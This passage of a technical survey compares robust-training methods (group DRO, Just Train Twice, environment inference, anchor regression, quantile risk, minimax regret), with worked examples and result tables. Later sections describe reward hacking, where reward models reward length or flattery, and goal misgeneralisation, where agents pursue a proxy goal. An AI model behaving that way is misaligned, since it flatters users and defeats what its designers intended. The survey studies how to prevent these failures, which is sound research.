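In a simulation, two groups started with the same number of users and similar accuracy, and users left in proportion to the errors they met. Under ERM, one group shrank by chance, and after about 300 rounds of retraining its accuracy collapsed in most runs. Accuracy stayed at about 80% under the robust objective.

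Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems on paid workers, who retyped tweets in African-American or standard American English. They used 1,000 responses to simulate how many users each system would keep. For the African-American tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight decline for the other tweets. The researchers assigned the dialects, so the workers weren't necessarily writing in their own.

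The upper bound is loose when losses vary more within groups than between them. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that noisy or malicious data can look just like a minority group. They also consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's errors more directly. They first train an ordinary network for a limited number of passes through the data, so that it learns the easy correlations but doesn't memorise the exceptions. They then train a final network on all the data, with many copies of each training example the first network misclassified.

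The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Only group DRO used group labels in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Worst-fraction loss | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, though the share ranges from about 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Its average accuracy is 4.2 points below the best method's.

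The errors identify the neglected group only roughly. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set and 19.1% of the errors, so about four in five errors come from other groups. When Liu and colleagues replaced every error with a random picture from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed (86%). The method evidently works by shifting the balance between groups, and it matters little which examples are used from each group.

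Recomputing the list of errors every 10 passes, instead of keeping it fixed, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%. Worst-fraction training reselects its examples at every step, which may explain why it gained so little.

The first model's errors also include mislabelled examples. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 photographs of cows and camels, 100 animals stand on the unusual background, and 2% of the labels are wrong on either background. A first model that goes by background misclassifies 98 correctly labelled pictures with the unusual background, which are the ones we want to find, and 198 wrongly labelled pictures with the usual background. If the final network trains on each error 20 times, the animal's shape is still the best guide to the label. If it trains on each error 50 times, wrong labels outnumber right ones on the usual background by 9,900 to 9,702, and the most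 accurate rule on the training data is to predict the opposite of what the background suggests.

Liu and colleagues therefore choose the number of repetitions by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ERM's figures in the table. A small validation set can be enough. With 119 labelled pictures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9%, though with half as many it was 76.0%. The method avoids most of the labelling, but someone still has to suspect that the model relies on the background before they can label it.

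### Inferring domains from a reference model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a first model's behaviour to create the domains that IRM needs. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\Phi$, usually with ERM.
2. Keep $\Phi$ fixed and split the training data into two domains so that the model violates invariance as much as possible. Each example $i$ gets a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to domain $e$, and the algorithm adjusts these probabilities to maximise the size of IRMv1's derivative, $\partial\tilde R_e(w\cdot\Phi)/\partial w$ at $w=1$, where $\tilde R_e$ is the loss weighted by $q_i(e)$.
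3. Train a new model with IRM, or another method that needs domains, on the inferred split.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies almost entirely on colour. The split that violates invariance most puts pictures whose colour matches the label in one domain and the rest in the other. As with the groups based on label and colour, colour then always predicts the label correctly in one part of the data and always incorrectly in the other, while the digit is equally reliable in both. The reliability of colour differs much less between the original domains.

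With inferred domains, IRM reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% with the original domains and 13.8% for ERM. The difference between the two IRM results is about as large as the variation between runs, so the method performed about as well as IRM with the original domains, without using their labels. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained group DRO with the inferred domains and reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO with the true labels.

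The method depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature, which here is colour. If the experimenters flip fewer than 10% of the labels, the digit predicts the label better than colour does, and ERM learns the digit. The split then separates pictures whose digit matches the label from those whose digit doesn't. This makes the digit look unstable and colour look invariant, which pushes IRM towards colour. Creager and colleagues found that their method failed in this range, where ERM did well. The method worked at every noise level when they used a reference model programmed to rely on colour, but building such a model requires knowing that colour is spurious.

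### Two worlds with the same pooled data

A better way of splitting the data can't remove this dependence, as *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves with two versions of Colored MNIST. The label depends on the digit in one version and on the colour in the other. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| Feature that determines the label | Digit, domain 1 | Digit, domain 2 | Colour, domain 1 | Colour, domain 2 |
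|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

When the two domains are pooled in equal parts, both versions give the same proportions. The digit matches the label in 75% of cases and colour matches it in 85%. Both features match in 63.75% of cases, only the digit in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A learner therefore cannot tell the versions apart from pooled data, however much it has, but can do so easily with domain labels.

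Lin and colleagues trained networks on images of both kinds. At test time, the spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of cases. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Domain labels | Digit determines the label | Colour determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

ERM relies on colour in both versions because colour predicts better in the pooled data. Environment inference then discards whatever ERM relies on. Its success on the original dataset therefore depends on the assumption that the easiest correlation to learn is the spurious one. This assumption is often plausible for photographs with conspicuous backgrounds, but it can't be confirmed from the data.

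The general theorem is that, for any pooled distribution of this kind, another account of the invariant features that includes spurious ones produces exactly the same distribution. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar result for graph data, on which two methods that infer domains did worse than ERM.

### What an auxiliary variable has to provide

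Lin and colleagues get around the impossibility with an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone took a picture. A network uses $Z$ alone to assign each example to one of $K$ domains. The objective is

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w,\Phi)-R_k(w_k,\Phi)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the assignment, $R_k$ the loss in inferred domain $k$ and $w_k$ a final classifier for that domain alone. The bracket measures how much a domain would gain from having its own classifier. The assignment tries to make this gain large, and the representation tries to make it small.

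Lin and colleagues prove that, when the model selects from a list of features, this method identifies the invariant ones under two conditions and some technical assumptions. First, given the invariant features, $Z$ must provide no further information about the target. Second, for every spurious feature, at least one split based on $Z$ must change the feature's relation to the target. They prove that both conditions are also necessary.

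Splitting the data by a model's errors breaks the condition on invariant features, because whether a prediction is wrong depends on the label. Even the correct rule looks unstable if we put the examples it gets right in one domain and the ones it gets wrong in another. For the same reason, $Z$ can't be a direct cause or effect of the target.

In an experiment with satellite data by Lin and colleagues, the choice of $Z$ affected accuracy. The task was to recognise types of land cover in Africa after training on other continents. ERM reached 58.3%, while the new method reached 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues explain that climate is a less good choice because it helps to predict land cover itself, which violates their conditions.

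In another test, networks learned to recognise smiles from CelebA training photographs in which smiling correlated with gender. The method didn't use the gender labels. Its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one other attribute as $Z$, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with seven. IRM with domains based on gender reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which smiling can produce, so the conditions may not have held exactly.

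### Pairs that differ in something irrelevant

Invariant learning can also keep a spurious feature because nobody thought to vary it across domains. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues used IRM to train a model to detect toxic comments, with two domains in which mentions of a demographic group predicted toxicity to different degrees. For mentions of Black people, IRM raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on test data where the correlation reversed. But the model used comment length, which was invariant across the two domains but doesn't make a comment toxic.

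A person can supply this information directly by rewriting a comment to be longer without changing the label it deserves. Researchers now use such pairs to train reward models, which score a language model's answers. A reward model $r$ learns from comparisons in which people marked the better of two answers. For a question $x$, the predicted probability that answer $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in direct preference optimisation. If the preferred answers in the data are often longer or more flattering, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length or flattery, and a language model trained on those scores will produce longer or more flattering answers.

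*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds pairs aimed at particular biases that the researchers have named. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead name what should matter. They ask a large language model to list the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and use its list to make two kinds of pairs:

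- The language model rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, with as little other change as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- Two answers appear under an unrelated question and count as a tie. Neither answers the question, so the reward model has no good reason to prefer the longer or better formatted one.

For a tie with a score difference of $\Delta$, the loss is $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)]$. It is smallest at $\Delta=0$, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at $\Delta=2$. Rewriting an answer to make it less clear may also change its length, so the reward model could learn to score by length from pairs meant to teach it clarity. The tie on the unrelated question penalises scoring by length.

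Srivastava and colleagues tested this method on RewardBench, which measures how often reward models pick the better of two answers. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares answers in pairs, accuracy was 87.8%, against 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. On safety questions, accuracy was 87.1%, against 77.5% for ordinary training and 74.7% for RRM. With a Qwen model, the method beat RRM by only 1.1 points overall and scored 3.1 points lower than RRM on difficult chat questions.

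They also made changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The Gemma model beat its rivals on 21 of 23 such changes. But its accuracy still fell by about 20% from the original questions, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to these changes remained.

Srivastava and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of spurious features, but it relies on the language model to list the right causal features and to change only one at a time. Their theory assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that causal features don't affect spurious ones. Length violates the second assumption whenever a clearer answer needs more words. Replacing the language model with a weaker, open one lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 87.8% to 85.2%, still above RRM. *DynaCF* (2026) instead controls the edits with rules. It uses simple substitutions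 chosen for the type of text, and leaves an example's weight unchanged if they produce no valid pair.

### When a pair is hard to make

Some attributes are hard to change in isolation. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of turning a response of length 100 into one of length 50 that is otherwise identical. It therefore requires the learned reward to be statistically independent of length, which doesn't require pairs of responses that differ only in length. Under the paper's causal diagram, this condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

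*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal parts of the reward model's representation. The average reward its model gave to mathematical answers barely changed with length (standard deviation 0.03 across length bins). A flat average is desirable only if short and long answers are equally good on average. If longer solutions are more often correct, a reward model that scores correctness should give them a higher average.

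Race and gender are easier to change in a question because only a few words need to differ, but the answers are open-ended and may differ harmlessly. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the gaps in answer quality between demographic groups.

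They can't simply require equal average rewards for the two prompts, because reward models learn only from comparisons within a prompt. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to every answer to prompt $x$ but not to its counterpart $x'$. A language model that behaves identically in both cases then scores 2.5 and 2.0, and training would try to correct a difference that doesn't exist. Demir and colleagues instead score both sets of answers under the same prompt, after a fixed rule $\tau$ has swapped words such as "she" and "he". For answers $y$ to $x$ and $y'$ to $x'$, the penalty is

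$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[r(x',y')]-\mathbb E[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

In the example, both averages under $x$ are now 2.5 and both under $x'$ are 2.0, so the penalty is zero. The reported results show smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality. Equal averages do not guarantee equal treatment, because a friendly but vague answer can earn the same reward as a blunt but precise one.

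The penalty also applies only where race or gender should make no difference, and people must decide where that is. A patient's sex matters to a question about prostate screening, but not to one about how to book an appointment. Demir and colleagues worked with domain experts to write a policy for labelling each pair relevant or irrelevant, and they train for equal treatment only on the pairs labelled irrelevant.

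## 2018 to 2026: methods between worst-case training and invariance

Domain labels, whether recorded or inferred, don't determine how far future domains may differ from the observed ones. Group DRO minimises the worst-case loss over mixtures of the observed domains only. The causal rule is the minimax choice against unlimited interventions on the features, but other rules predict better when the real changes are moderate. Several methods optimise against a set of possible future domains between these two extremes, and most use the differences among the training domains to define that set.

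### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, work with linear models and an "anchor" $A$, a variable that records a source of variation such as the location, the day or the experimental batch. Neither the features nor the target may influence the anchor, and the method needs it only in training. If a rule with coefficients $b$ makes errors $r=Y-b^\top X$, the objective for a list of domains is

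$$\min_b\ \mathbb E\big[(r-\mathbb E[r\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[(\mathbb E[r\mid A])^2\big].$$

The part without $\gamma$ measures how much the errors vary within each domain. The part multiplied by $\gamma$ measures how far each domain's average error is from zero. At $\gamma=1$ the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. A larger $\gamma$ pushes the average error towards zero in every domain.

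Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an example that we can read as the river with the hidden onshore wind $H$. Let $A$ be $+1$ in the wet season and $-1$ in the dry one, with

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. The error of the rule $bX$ is $(1-b)A+(3-b)H+(1-b)\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y$, so the objective is

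$$(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1+\gamma(1-b)^2,$$

which is smallest at $b=(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. Now suppose that a new climate replaces the seasonal term $A$ with a fixed shift $t$. The squared error is the same expression with $t^2$ in place of $\gamma$. The objective therefore equals the worst-case squared error over all shifts of size up to $\sqrt\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Coefficient on rainfall | Squared error, no shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
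|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Limit of large $\gamma$ | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the limit, the method returns the causal coefficient, 1. But with $\gamma=5$, it has a lower error than the causal rule for every shift smaller than about 3.5.

The equality with a worst case holds for any number of features, provided the model is linear. The uncertainty set then contains only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and $\gamma$ sets how much larger those shifts may be than in training.

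If the anchor affects the target or the hidden variables directly, the method no longer leads to the causal rule. If the season changes the wind instead, so that $H=A+\varepsilon_H$ and $X=H+\varepsilon_X$, the coefficient tends to 3 as $\gamma$ grows. At that limit the squared error is 5 for any shift $t$ in the wind, while the causal coefficient of 1 has a squared error of $5+4t^2$. The causal coefficient's minimax guarantee covers interventions on the features, but a change in the wind also affects the river other than through rainfall.

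Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted demand for rental bicycles in Washington, D.C., from the weather, using 17,379 hourly counts and treating each day as a domain. The best $\gamma$ for the 90th percentile of the daily errors was about 2, which lowered that percentile by 10% compared with ordinary regression, while the best for the 5th percentile was about 0.35. They chose both values using the test data. For practical use, they recommend choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation that holds out whole days, which assumes that future days will differ from past ones in roughly the way past days differed from each other.

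### Extrapolating the risks

Anchor regression needs a linear model. Krueger and colleagues extend the uncertainty set for any model by working only with each domain's risk. Group DRO takes the largest weighted average of the risks over nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Their method, risk extrapolation, lets the weights fall to a negative limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_{e=1}^m\lambda_eR_e(f)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^mR_e(f).$$

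The two sides are equal because each of the $m$ domains gets at least the minimum weight $\lambda_{\min}$ and the weights add up to 1, so the worst choice puts the remaining $1-m\lambda_{\min}$ on the domain with the highest risk. At $\lambda_{\min}=0$ this is group DRO. As $\lambda_{\min}$ falls, any difference between the risks adds more to the objective.

In the training domains of Colored MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 20% and 10%, and the digit rule has an error rate of 25% in both. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the objective is $2\times20-10=30$ for colour and $2\times25-25=25$ for the digit, so the digit rule has the lower objective. The two rules score equally at $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$. The colour rule's 30 is its percentage error in a domain where colour disagrees with the label for 30% of the pictures. With $\lambda_{\min}=-7$, the extrapolated domain is the test domain, where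 colour and label disagree for 90%. Below $-8$, some kinds of picture have a negative probability in the extrapolated "domains".

Extrapolation works here because the test domain lies on the line through the two training domains. Like IRM, it would keep using colour if colour were equally reliable in both.

Krueger and colleagues found a penalty on the variance of the risks simpler, more stable and more effective in practice:

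$$\min_f\ \sum_{e=1}^mR_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

With $\beta=0$ this is average-case training, and with a very large $\beta$ the only aim is to equalise the risks. For the two rules above, the variance of the risks is 0.0025 for colour and zero for the digit, so the digit rule has the lower objective once $\beta$ exceeds 80.

On Colored MNIST, the variance penalty reached 68.7% test accuracy, against 66.9% for IRM and 66.1% for the version with negative weights. These results used the IRM paper's settings, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge tuning on the test set. When they used the DomainBed software and chose the settings on held-out training data, the variance penalty scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%. The two methods were within a percentage point of each other on three natural-image datasets.

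The variance penalty outperformed IRM on three variants of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between domains, but few settings worked well. In a search over 340 random combinations of settings, at one strong level of imbalance per variant, it beat guessing in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials, while IRM never did.

Equal risk across domains can identify causes under strong assumptions. Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, a rule has the causal coefficients if its risk is equal across domains that include three interventions on each feature, each setting the feature to a different constant. The risk of a wrong rule is a quadratic function of that constant, so it can be equal for at most two of the three interventions.

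The proof also assumes that the target is equally noisy in every domain. This assumption fails in the IRM paper's example, where the noise levels are 10 and 20. The causal rule's risks are also 10 and 20, so a method that requires equal risks rejects it. By the formula for $R_s$, only one linear rule has equal risks at both noise levels. It predicts $Y$ from the effect $X_2$ alone and has a risk of 1 in both domains. If the effect reverses, that rule's risk at $s=10$ is 81, compared with 10 for the causal rule. Krueger and colleagues found that their method performed poorly in the IRM paper's simulations where the noise differed by domain. IRM doesn't have this problem because it compares the best final rules rather than the risks.

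### A high quantile instead of the maximum

The limit $\lambda_{\min}$ and the weight $\beta$ are hard to interpret, because nothing about an application says whether $\beta$ should be 10 or 10,000. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, replace them with a probability. They assume that the training and test domains are independent draws from one distribution over domains, such as all the hospitals that might adopt a diagnostic tool. A model's risk then varies randomly from domain to domain, and their method, quantile risk minimisation, solves

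$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_e\{R_e(f)\le t\}\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, this finds the model with the lowest upper bound on risk that holds in 90% of domains. With $\alpha=1$, it minimises the worst-case risk over every domain that has any chance of occurring, and with $\alpha=0.5$, it minimises the median risk across domains.

With only $m$ training domains, the highest observed risk is a poor estimate of the top of the risk distribution. Eastwood and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the training risks, with a tail that extends beyond the largest one. If the curve is a normal distribution, the $\alpha$-quantile is the mean of the risks plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so quantile risk minimisation is close to the variance penalty. The multiple grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. In the Colored MNIST example, the colour rule's error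 rates have a mean of 15% and a sample standard deviation of 7.1 points, so the method chooses the digit rule if $\alpha$ is above 0.92.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of domains and examples grows. They say that with few domains, $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the method is but is less precise as a probability. They also prove that, as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the method finds the causal coefficients of a linear model under certain conditions. One condition is again that the causal rule has the same risk in every domain.

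The wildlife pictures from *WILDS* suit the method better, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The table gives the test loss.

| Training | Average over cameras | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
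| Quantile, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

A setting of 0.9 gives the best 90th-percentile result and 0.99 gives the best worst-case result, as the theory predicts. The method also improves the average, which is harder to explain. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample or more difficult than the training cameras, which would contradict the assumption that both come from the same distribution.

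"Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization" argues that averaging results over test domains has hidden the benefits of earlier methods. Its table supports this for IRM at the 90th percentile, but IRM does worse than ERM on the worst camera, and group DRO does worse than ERM in all three columns. On five DomainBed datasets, which have too few domains for meaningful quantiles, the paper's method averaged 64.1% accuracy and ERM 63.3%.

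### Subtracting the best achievable loss

A high risk, a high quantile of risk and unequal risks can all result from noise that no model could remove. The remedy is Savage's: compare regrets instead of losses. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, apply it to a family $\mathcal P$ of distributions:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big[R_P(f)-\inf_{f'\in\mathcal F}R_P(f')\Big].$$

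In their example, the task is to estimate an average under squared error. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only permitted estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Loss, constant source | Loss, noisy source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better compromise. DRO gives 0.6 because noise adds 0.25 to the loss of any estimate in the noisy source, so that source determines the maximum. Minimax regret subtracts the best achievable loss in each source, which removes the 0.25 and gives 0.3.

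Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours DRO. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) on two distributions. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret picks the second model. DRO picks the third, which is only 0.01 worse than the second on the first distribution and 0.5 better on the other. Minimax regret makes the worse choice because it measures regret on the first distribution against the first model's loss of 0, which no reasonable compromise can match. A model that overfits one domain could cause the same problem.

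The best achievable loss on each distribution is unknown, so the method estimates it by training a separate model on each one. Agarwal and Zhang show that the guarantee still holds with these estimates. If every distribution in $\mathcal P$ reweights the training distribution by a factor of at most $B$, the trained model's worst regret exceeds the lowest possible value by at most order $B/\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples. If $B$ doubles, keeping the same bound requires four times as much data. With squared error and a convex class of models, the bound improves to order $B/n$.

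They remark that one can read IRM as minimising pooled risk while keeping regret small in every domain. But regret in that reading is relative to the best model of any kind, whereas IRM compares only final rules that use the same representation. The difference matters for spurious features. At noise level 10, the causal rule has a risk of 10 and the best linear rule has a risk of 0.91, so the causal rule's regret is 9.1 and requiring small regret would exclude it. Minimax regret corrects for noise, but the comparison of baselines showed that it still relies on the effect in that example.

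### Shifts in directions nobody observed

All these methods rely on the training domains to show which directions of change matter. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what any method can guarantee when the test domain changes in a new direction. In their model,

$$X_e=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^{*\top}X_e+\xi,$$

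where the shift $A_e$ differs between domains and the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ may depend on each other because of hidden variables. The training data determine $\beta^*$ only along directions in which some training domain shifted.

Suppose the river's level depends on rainfall and snowmelt, and the training valleys differ in rainfall but not in snowmelt. Within every valley, the river is high when snowmelt is high. The snowmelt may raise the river, or a hidden warm wind may both melt the snow and raise the river. Both explanations would produce the same training data, but they lead to different errors once snowmelt shifts on its own. The data therefore can't determine a single value for the worst-case risk over future domains, and Kostin and colleagues call this risk partially identified.

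They define the worst-case robust risk by adding a second maximum. The inner one is over the permitted test shifts, as usual, and the outer one is over every account of the data that agrees with the training domains. The result is finite only if the analyst puts some limit on the unknown coefficients. If $c$ is the largest possible size of the undetermined part of $\beta^*$, and shifts in new directions have strength $\gamma'$, those directions add

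$$\gamma'\,(c+\lVert b_{\text{new}}\rVert)^2$$

to the risk of a rule $b$, where $b_{\text{new}}$ is the part of $b$ that lies in the new directions. For snowmelt with $c=1$ and $\gamma'=4$, a rule that ignores it pays 4. A rule that gives it a weight of 0.5 pays 9, because the true effect might be $-1$.

A rule can avoid the extra 5 by ignoring snowmelt, but no rule can avoid the 4. When $\gamma'$ is above a threshold, the best rule gives no weight to the new directions. Below it, giving them some weight can be worthwhile, because they improve ordinary accuracy. The worst-case risks of anchor regression and ordinary regression also grow in proportion to $\gamma'$, generally faster than the best achievable risk. Raising $\gamma$ in anchor regression does not account for the new directions, because it only enlarges the shifts in directions already seen.

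Kostin and colleagues tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells, predicting each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of the three was knocked out. When the test cells had the same knockout, anchor regression and the related method DRIG had the lowest errors. When a third of the test cells had a different knockout, both did worse than ordinary regression. The new method's error stayed fairly stable, and its advantage grew with the share of new knockouts.

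The method can't discover the new directions. The analyst has to say which directions might shift, how far, and how large the unknown effects might be. Kostin and colleagues compute the solution only for linear models, though they expect the ideas to extend to linear shifts in learned features.

### Agents that pursue a proxy

Developers can also enlarge the training set by using a simulator to generate new conditions on demand. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* to address the problem of the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Such an agent pursues a proxy goal, which required the same behaviour as the intended goal during training.

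In the simplest example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes and the reward for finding it is 1, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average reward may therefore produce this agent, which could fail in nearly every maze after deployment. The general theorem establishes that average-case training permits such a policy, not that it will find one.

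The same agent's regret is close to 1 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, however rare such mazes are. Since the agent sees the whole maze, a single policy can in principle be optimal in all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and therefore on average over any mix of mazes. Minimising the worst-case loss would not give this guarantee. If the set contains a maze where walls block off the cheese, every policy gets a reward of zero there, so all policies have the same worst-case loss. Their regret in that maze is also zero, so the maze doesn't affect minimax regret.

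In practice an algorithm has to search for mazes with high regret. One method in the study samples mazes from the original training distribution, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the mazes it has kept. Both estimate regret as the best reward the agent has received in a maze minus its current average reward there. For comparison, the experimenters also calculated the best possible reward exactly.

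Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with domain randomisation, which trains on mazes drawn at random from a fixed distribution, in three environments:

- In the first, the cheese is in the corner in most training mazes and elsewhere at test.
- In the second, the cheese is on a dish in most training mazes and apart from it at test.
- In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting them.

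The share of training mazes that reveal the difference between goal and proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Domain randomisation needed about 10% of these mazes to learn the intended goal in the corner and key environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In the corner environment, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every share tested above zero.

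ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the key environment when it used estimated regret. Chests are rare in the revealing mazes, so the agent seldom gets a high reward there by chance. The best reward so far is therefore well below the best possible one, and the estimated regret is too low even when the agent plays badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that the approach will improve as AI systems do, because more capable systems would be better at finding mazes with high regret. The key environment gives reason to doubt this, because estimating regret there required knowing what a good player could achieve, which was harder to find out in the more complex task.

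The search also has to be able to reach the revealing mazes. When the training distribution contained none, the methods failed unless ACCEL's edits could create them. The simulator's designer therefore decides what the worst case can contain, even without knowing the proxy. The reward also has to be correct in those rare mazes. If it also rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, running there could have no regret, and the search would not select those mazes.
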